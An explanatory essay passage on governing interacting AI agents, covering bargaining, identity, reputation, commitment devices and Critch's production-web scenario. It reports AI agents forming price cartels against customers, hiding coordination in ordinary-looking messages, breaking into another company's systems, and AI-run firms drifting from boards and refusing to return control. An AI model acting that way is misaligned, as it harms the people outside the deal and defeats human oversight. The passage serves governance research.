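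The problem gets worse when many people must agree. Krier considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any of whom could hold out for an absurd price. He suggests the owners privately tell a shared program the least they would accept, and the program then make the developer one offer that pays every owner the same price. He thinks owners would then gain nothing by exaggerating.

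This isn't quite right if everyone must consent. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The third owner's figure sets the common price at $30,000, and she can raise everyone's payment by claiming $40,000. The scheme can also block a good project. The owners' true minimums add up to $60,000, but the developer has to pay $90,000, so a developer who could afford only $75,000 will give up. Krier's second safeguard is a regular tax on whatever price an owner claims. It would discourage exaggeration but also charge people for saying they don't want to sell their homes.

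A more promising reply is that agents may be able to prove things that people can only assert. Schmidt Sciences invites research on ways for agents to verify their resources, their outputs and what their principals have authorised them to do. Some of these methods use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one of Krier's examples, an airline serves nuts to everyone because it can't tell a deadly allergy from a mild one. A passenger's agent could prove that a doctor had diagnosed a severe allergy without handing over the rest of her medical record.

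Proof would help most where the relevant facts are already on record, such as a firm's costs, stock or budget. But there is no record of how much Dana wants a bicycle. Her agent could prove that she gave it a limit of $50, but she might have given it a false limit, knowing that the agent would have to show it to others. There is also no record of how much people mind many of the harms that Krier most wants them to bargain over, such as noise and a spoilt view.

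Making bargaining easier can even destroy information. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows that a person is serious. When a tailored job application took an evening to write, an employer could infer that the applicant was serious, but AI can now produce hundreds of them. The reader thought AI interviewers might make up for some of this loss, but wasn't sure which effect would be larger.

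### Good deals for everyone at the table

The Coase theorem predicts a good result for the people who take part in the bargain, but Anthropic's pricing game shows what can happen to everybody else. Three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook form of this game, named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so competition should push the price down almost to cost.

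For example, suppose five sellers buy a product at $10, charge $15 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes 20 × $5 = $100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to $14.90 attracts all 100 customers and makes $490, until another seller undercuts it. The customers gain from each cut. If the sellers agree never to charge less than $15, they keep making a total of $500 per round.

When Anthropic gave its agents a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. For the sellers, this was successful Coasean bargaining. They quickly found a deal that suited them all, but the customers who would pay for it had no say.

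Even when the agents couldn't talk directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because fierce competition would also lead sellers to match prices. Prices well above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic's account doesn't include the prices. All the agents were Claude models, which tend to make the same choices in the same situation, so a group of different models might find it harder to settle on a price without talking.

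The cartels that Claude formed in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated vending-machine market, were a similar case. Cartels are profitable, so the agents were serving their owners rather well, at least while nobody caught them. The cartels disappeared when Anthropic left out the training it blamed for them. That change made Claude less willing to enrich its owner at other people's expense, which is a good thing for a developer to want but goes beyond loyalty.

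It may also be hard to sustain. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit might prefer an agent that still fixes prices, and another developer could sell her one. Anderson expects more exploitative behaviour if laboratories train agents in competitive tasks where the goal is to make money. He argues that adding an AI grader to penalise such behaviour may not solve this, because models will be under pressure to collude more subtly as long as collusion earns a high reward.

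Krier's first reply is that an agent's loyalty should have limits. He wants agents to put the law first, then their provider's terms, then the user's wishes, so an agent should refuse to join an illegal cartel. This would cover an explicit agreement on minimum prices if anyone could detect it, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Motwani and colleagues showing that agents can hide coordination in ordinary-looking messages. And competition law generally forbids agreements between sellers but lets them match public prices independently. If agents can keep prices high just by watching a listings board, obeying the law won't protect customers.

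Krier also replies that the people who lose out can get agents of their own. In one of his examples, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price. Customers could likewise form a buying club and refuse to pay more than $11. A buying club is a good answer to a cartel because it can reserve its low prices for members, which gives people a reason to join.

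Clean air is harder to bargain over, because nobody can reserve it for those who paid. Suppose ten neighbours each lose $2 a day to the van's fumes, and the firm, which saves $8 a day by driving there, has the right to do so. Together the neighbours would gain by paying the firm $10 a day to take another route. But each neighbour would get the same clean air without contributing if enough of the others paid. An agent loyal to one neighbour will therefore say that its principal hardly notices the fumes. If all ten agents do this, the van keeps coming. The coalition works much better when the residents hold the right and the factory has to pay them, so much depends on the starting rights that Krier leaves to politics.

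### Critch's production web

The German petrol stations and the simulated cartels harmed customers a little at a time. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch describes how ordinary competition between companies could lead to human extinction without any single person or AI system causing it.

In his story, AI becomes able to do managers' jobs and then engineers' jobs, and each time, companies that don't use it lose out to those that do. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can obtain materials, build factories and generate power without help from any other company. At first, people enjoy plentiful, cheap goods. But the companies work too fast for regulators to follow, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something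 is wrong, they depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, AI replaces the engineers before the managers, and in another, the banks adapt and keep up for longer. They all end the same way because competition drives the process and someone will always take the next step. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. If one company slows down, a faster one replaces it, so aligning or closing a single company would change little. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one person to stay behind.

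Paul Christiano, who defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, thought the story described misaligned systems. In a long exchange under the essay, he asked Critch to identify the decision at which an aligned company would stop benefiting its owners. He argued that such a company might well be fully automated and extremely productive, but it would be earning money for shareholders who want to stay alive. If oxygen were running out, it would try to secure some for them. He also asked why an automated chief executive that could see a disaster coming wouldn't explain it to the board.

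Critch answered that the board would already have told the chief executive to check in less often, because regular meetings make a company slow and the board is worried about faster rivals. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A value of 0.9999 looks close enough to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero.

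Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he didn't accept the defence. For him, central examples of misalignment include a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and one that takes people's resources and won't give them back when asked. He thought the scenario was dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems had these faults.

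Part of this dispute is about what "misalignment" means. Großmann warns that if people infer misalignment from a bad outcome, they can blame it for any failure, which makes the claim untestable. He would judge a system against a standard fixed beforehand. By that standard, the chief executive in Critch's story does nothing wrong when it warns the board and then obeys, but it fails if it later refuses to return control when the board asks. Critch therefore has to explain how a company gets from that obedience to that refusal, and the missing explanation is a real weakness in his story.

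They also disagreed about how strong competition would be. Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if the average investor saved 99 per cent of its income and a more humane one saved 95 per cent, the humane investor's share of the world's wealth would only halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share falls by only about 30 per cent.) People could live very well on the extra 4 per cent of income that the humane investor didn't save.

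Critch described a different risk, in which two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them, and its companies help that culture pull ahead. The other culture copies those companies to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm anyone, but the efficient companies come to dominate both cultures and make deals with one another. Christiano asked why these companies would help one another. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose business, so competition ought to weed out such generosity. Critch replied that two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less if both gained from it, but he gave no detailed example, and they left the question unresolved.

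### Would good advisers prevent it?

Christiano thought that aligning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent the production web, though not every catastrophe that AI might cause. If every director, shareholder and head of government had a competent AI adviser that was really trying to help, he thought aligned companies would see the danger, tell their owners and look for agreements to avoid it. Another participant, Vanessa Kosoy, added that people could ask aligned systems to work out how to cooperate, though she wanted more research before relying on this.

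Carl Shulman made the most concrete version of the argument. He said that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else were going to die. These governments regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much less serious reasons. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they are far enough ahead of everyone else to be able to slow down. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk. The United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

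Critch was less confident. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance this century that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single system. Both he and Christiano accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Critch thought an agreement among the competitors would stop the race, so he wanted pressure from governments and more research on how AI-run companies and countries could reach one. Christiano also valued better coordination, but expected more from improving existing human institutions than from most of the technical research that Critch favoured.

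A good adviser can't always solve the problem by telling the truth. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can make $1 million by drawing water from a river, but does $5 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000. A company's own owners bear only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so their adviser should tell them that they will gain by drawing the water whatever the others do. The adviser should also tell them that if all the companies draw water, the owners will together be $4 billion worse off. That gives them a reason to seek an agreement, but not to stop alone.

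Shulman's argument is a strong reply to Critch, but it is convincing because governments could impose such an agreement, so it gives little support to the idea that loyal agents and commerce would be enough. It also depends on power staying concentrated. Shulman said his conclusion could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Companies that agreed to slow down without a government may also break antitrust law, as Critch mentions in passing, because an agreement among competitors to slow down can look very much like the minimum prices that the agents agreed on in Anthropic's game.

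Honest advisers can also be wrong. Another participant imagined two countries whose military AI systems sincerely recommend threatening automatic retaliation. The leaders agree, something triggers the retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems that were so bad at forecasting. That seems right for a well-tested system. It is less reassuring if leaders assume, as the other participant feared, that a system that excels at most tasks must be good at this one too.

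### What commerce can be expected to supply

People will pay for agents that get them what they want, so companies have a strong reason to make agents capable and at least apparently loyal. Krier relies on this incentive. He argues that nobody wants an agent that games its instructions, and that if users can switch easily, they will soon abandon one that serves somebody else. Critch also expected the big technology companies to work hard on making AI systems do what the companies want, which is partly why he wanted more researchers to study bargaining instead.

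Christiano was more doubtful, even about this. He thought that, for many purposes, people would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that kept the board satisfied and passed the best available audits. Project Deal gives his doubt some support. Competition can only discourage faults that customers can see, and the people with weaker agents rated their deals as fair.

Commerce should also supply ways for agents to find one another, communicate and pay, since both sides of a sale benefit from them. Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to deal with some multi-agent safety problems, but others to "fall through the gaps". It says the new protocols for agents tend to put usefulness ahead of security. This may be hard to correct later, because each company that adopts a protocol gives others a reason to use the same one.

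Most of the gaps the funders list concern people outside the deal, or harm that no single buyer would pay to prevent. Besides ways to detect collusion and trace failures, they ask for tests of whether a group of agents has dangerous abilities that its members lack individually, ways to settle disputes when an agreement breaks down, and defences against agents that make threats or pretend to be many separate parties. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game would have had no reason to buy a collusion detector. Their customers would have wanted one, but each would have preferred that someone else pay for it.

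## Whether agents with many owners can be governed, and by whom

A government can force companies into agreements they would never reach by themselves, but it can only enforce a rule on agents whose owners it can find and whose actions it can stop in time. Supporters of centralised control would give one authority the access and legal power to find those owners and stop those actions. Under shared rule, owners, platforms and governments would each govern part of the system and follow common standards.

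### Sight, reach and speed

If an agent floods a restaurant-booking website with requests, the website's operator can see the requests but not who owns the agent. The company that supplies the agent's language model has the owner's account details, but it can't tell which of its customers is causing the trouble. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that victims have no reliable way to connect the two sets of records. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attack gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

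Investigators can trace an incident by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but each incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations. If the owner runs the model on their own computer, no model supplier has records that could help.

An overseer also needs legal power over the owner, who may live abroad. Governments have solved similar problems before. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international rules. Agents are harder to govern this way because an owner can move one to a server in another country within minutes, whereas an airliner is hard to hide and has to land somewhere.

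Full authority over an agent doesn't help if an instruction reaches it too late. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because another company has accepted the deal, the buyer can't cancel it alone and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

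### Where one authority is enough

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their report for the Australian government, but the report doesn't commit the government to any policy. They sort uses of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trusting another agent | Who can act |
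|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One firm's coding agents | The same firm runs it | That firm |
| Federated governance | Sellers' pricing agents in one online marketplace | Its owner has accepted the same rules | Each owner for its own agents, and the marketplace for dealings between them |
| Open environment | A shopping agent that deals with strangers' agents on the internet | Voluntary checks, if both sides support them | Each owner for its own agents, and voluntary groups for the rest |

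A single authority can work well for a firm's own agents, because the firm can test them together, keep one log and stop them all. It can also work for a single exchange or marketplace, whose operator can suspend a trader's agent without owning it. The authority still has to notice what is happening, which OpenAI failed to do before the break-in. Most agents that companies use today are in the first tier. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other businesses in mid-2026 and found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with its suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people.

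But companies can leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues say that a company enters a new tier by choosing to deploy agents there, but they warn that a customer may send an agent to a service the company built for people. The company then has a stranger's agent in its system and may not know it. Similarly, a trader in a marketplace could persuade another trader's agent to continue their conversation on an outside channel, where the marketplace's operator can't see it.

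### When agents meet again

Agents that expect to meet again can have a reason to cooperate even if nobody oversees them both. In the prisoner's dilemma over restaurant tables, Dana's assistant did best by grabbing tables because the game was played once. Suppose instead that the two assistants meet every Friday, and that each refrains from grabbing tables until the other does, then grabs them every Friday from then on.

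An assistant gets its user *T* (5) by grabbing while the other waits, *R* (3) when both wait, and *P* (1) when both grab. How much next Friday's payoff counts compared with this Friday's is *d*, a number between 0 and 1. *d* is low if the user is impatient or the assistants may never meet again.

If Dana's assistant always waits, it gets *R* every week, which is worth

*R* + *dR* + *d*<sup>2</sup>*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *d*)

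If it grabs, it gets *T* this week and *P* in every later week, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Waiting is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, waiting is worth at least as much as grabbing if *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, waiting is worth 30 and grabbing is worth 14. If *d* is 0.2, waiting is worth 3.75 and grabbing is worth 5.25.

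This condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each assistant expects the other to grab every week, both will grab, however patient they are. An unusually large temptation can also end a long partnership. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that build up trust and then cheat when the stakes are highest. If grabbing were worth 50 on one Friday, Dana's assistant would gain 47 points by grabbing that night and lose 2 on every later Friday, so it would cooperate only if *d* were at least 47/49, or about 0.96.

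### Agents that change their names

The threat of retaliation works only if Omar's assistant can recognise the agent that cheated it. If Dana's assistant could register under a new name every Friday, Omar's would treat it as a stranger with a clean record. Dana's assistant would then get 5 every week by grabbing and 3 by waiting, so it would grab no matter how patient it was.

Charging for names would help if the price were high enough, because an assistant that cheats has to buy a new name every week, while an honest one pays only once. If *d* is 0.9, honesty is the better choice only when a name costs at least 2.2 points, which is most of what an honest newcomer would earn in its first week.

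Agents are also easy to copy. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many, for example by registering a hundred agents that all recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each. An owner could also earn a good reputation with a careful agent, then run a reckless one under the same name.

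Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest linking agents to people or companies, much as licence plates link cars to drivers. In this process, which they call *identity binding*, someone checks who the owner is and then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. The owner's name needn't be public, and access to it might be limited to a court. If bad behaviour goes on the owner's record rather than the agent's, the owner can't escape it by renaming the agent. This works less well for companies, because in many places a dishonest owner can set up a new one cheaply.

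Even if agents can be reliably identified, someone still has to judge how they behaved. Reid and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models give praise too much weight when they pass on what they have heard about other agents. A reputation system would therefore have to reward agents for reporting bad experiences, in addition to resisting Sybil attacks. Reid and colleagues knew of no system in use that did either.

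### What systems in use can check

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers exchange messages and tasks. Each agent has an *Agent Card*, a file that lists its skills, its address and how other agents should log in. The developer can sign the card digitally, so others can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. Dana's assistant can use the signature to check that it has reached the right restaurant's agent, but not whether that agent is lying about a free table. A2A doesn't keep a shared record of how agents have behaved or hold deposits for them, so anyone who wants those services has to add them.

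Identity is easier to establish when an institution already knows the owner. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an AI agent to pay for things through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase, and the cardholder's bank knows whose card it used.

Reid and colleagues say that the technical standards for checking an agent's credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents on the open internet. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections and became almost universal. A company can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. Nobody can make the owner of a self-hosted agent apply for one.

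Chan and colleagues point out that some tools are useful even if few people adopt them. A company benefits from being able to undo its own agent's mistakes whether or not its rivals can do the same. But an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so companies have less reason to be the first to adopt IDs.

### Promises written in code

Agents that will never meet again can't rely on retaliation. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described another way for them to cooperate, called *program equilibrium*. Each side submits a computer program that can read the other side's program before it acts. Suppose Dana and Omar both submit this one:

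> If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, grab.

The programs match, so both wait and each person gets 3. If Dana submits any other program, Omar's will grab, and she will get 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching programs, so both waiting is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. Omar can believe Dana's promise because his program can read the code that will carry it out.

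Requiring the programs to match exactly is fragile, since an extra space in one would make both grab. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate if they can prove the other program will too, so they can work together even if they are written differently.

Real agents would have much more to prove. Omar's assistant would need to know which model, instructions and tools Dana's was using, and that she couldn't change them before the booking. It would also need proof that she didn't have a second assistant booking tables under another name. Dana may not want to reveal her instructions, particularly if they include the most she is willing to pay. Even if all this were proved, two copies of a language model running the same code can behave differently, because they may remember different things and their answers are partly random.

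Restricting what an agent can do is more practical than proving what it will do. Dana's and Omar's assistants could sign an agreement that makes the booking website accept only one reservation from each of them. Neither assistant would have to understand how the other worked. Chan and colleagues call tools that enforce such agreements *commitment devices*. However, both assistants would have to trust the website, and Dana could still evade the agreement by using a second assistant unless the website could link both assistants to her.

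### Liability and emergency stops

Lawsuits and firing don't deter AI agents, so the law has to act on their owners, which requires finding them. Suppose an agent will do $1,000 of damage unless its owner spends $200 to prevent it, and victims trace the owner in one case out of ten. The owner would pay $100 on average for the damage, so a purely selfish owner wouldn't spend the $200. Liability is also hard to apply when a harm has many small causes, such as a traffic jam that ten firms' delivery agents create together.

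Emergency stops have a similar gap. An exchange can halt its own trading, but a fault in a popular online tool could reach agents on dozens of platforms at once. Reid and colleagues say no single operator could stop such a failure. Operators also have a reason to hesitate, because it is unclear whether the law would protect one that halted everyone's business. Governments could settle this in advance by deciding who may order a stop and who pays for a false alarm.

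### Cartels and threats

Tools that help agents keep their promises can also help them collude, because the condition for cooperation applies to cartels too. In the earlier example, five sellers each made $100 a round at the agreed price, and any one of them could make $490 once by undercutting the others. If the price then fell to cost, leaving no profit for anyone, the cartel could last when *d* was at least (490 − 100)/(490 − 0), or about 0.8. Reliable identities make cartels easier to sustain, because a seller that cheats can't return under a new name.

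With a commitment device, the sellers wouldn't even need patience. Each could put down a $400 deposit that it would automatically lose if it undercut the others. A seller would gain only $390 by undercutting, so none of them would do it.

Agents can also use commitment devices to make threats. Suppose Dana's assistant publishes its program first: "If Omar's program always waits, toss a coin to decide whether to wait or grab. Otherwise, grab." Omar gets 1.5 on average if he gives in and at most 1 if he refuses, so he should give in, and Dana then gets 4 on average. If both assistants published such demands at the same moment, neither would give in, and each person would get 1. Commitment devices meant to prevent conflict could therefore start a race to make the first threat.

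Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, and the operator of a commitment device could do the same. But the operator would then have to read the contracts and judge their purpose. That loss of privacy is reasonable in a public marketplace, though many people would object to it in personal matters.

### Standards that are hard to change

Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is much cheaper to build now than it will be once many agents are in use, when some of it may be impossible to add. The agents' environment is changing fast. Reid and colleagues cite research on tools published through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to other software, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

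But an early standard may be a bad one, and it becomes harder to replace as more agents depend on it. Large companies may also adopt incompatible standards, which would make it hard for their customers' agents to work together or for customers to switch companies.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could put off building infrastructure for abilities that agents don't have yet. They give the example of commitment devices, which are most useful to agents that can negotiate complex agreements. Some agents can now do this, so the argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2025. It still makes sense to settle how agents prove who owns them before how they make contracts or earn reputations, because nearly every other safeguard depends on identity and no reputation system is yet good enough to make universal.

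### Who runs the registry

Whoever issues identities to agents could shut people out, as a market operator could. Several competing issuers would each have less power, but a careless one might register anybody who paid, so someone would have to decide which issuers to trust. On the web, the companies behind a few popular browsers largely decide which issuers of website certificates to trust. A registry for agents could likewise seem decentralised while depending on a handful of companies.

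Cancelling an identity is also harder without a central operator. Reid and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Governments are starting to choose between these designs. In May 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform to register agents, along with their developers, abilities and proof of compliance with the rules. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise an identity system for open environments, though they don't recommend a policy. No such body has taken on this role yet.

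In May 2026, researchers, companies and officials from around the world met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety. They agreed most on giving agents identities that others can check. They found methods for detecting and repairing the harm that agents do much less mature. They concluded that developers, the businesses that use agents and cloud providers would have to share responsibility, because none of them controls the whole system. Some popular agents already ignore voluntary rules, such as website files that list the pages automated visitors should avoid.

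### Kinds of mixture

In practice, the choice is mostly between mixtures of central and shared rule. For example, a central registry can leave owners free to decide what their agents do, and a decentralised market still needs courts. Reid and colleagues use the term *polycentric governance*, borrowed from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, for a system in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. Ostrom found that communities sharing resources such as pastures and fisheries could avoid ruining them without handing them to one owner, under conditions such as monitoring, enforceable limits and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

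Her findings are encouraging for a marketplace with known members, where agents can watch one another and the operator can punish cheating, but less so for the open internet, where a cheat can return under another name. The limits also have to bind everyone who uses the resource, because voluntary restraint is unlikely to last.

Mixtures also don't settle who has final authority. If American and Chinese regulators gave the same group of agents conflicting orders, a shared standard for identity wouldn't determine which order to obey. A singleton, as Bostrom describes it, would settle this, but no outsider could check its power. Governments could instead agree to carry out each other's requests to stop an agent in a short list of emergencies, and keep control of everything else.

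How much central power is justified depends on the harm. A town can tolerate a few agents that break the booking rules, so it can rely on reputations, deposits and fines. A single agent that helps someone make a pandemic virus could do more damage than any fine could cover, so governments have a stronger case for acting before such agents reach a market, by controlling the most capable models and the computers that run them. This control becomes much harder once anyone can download a sufficiently capable model and run it at home, where neither a central authority nor a marketplace operator is likely to detect it.
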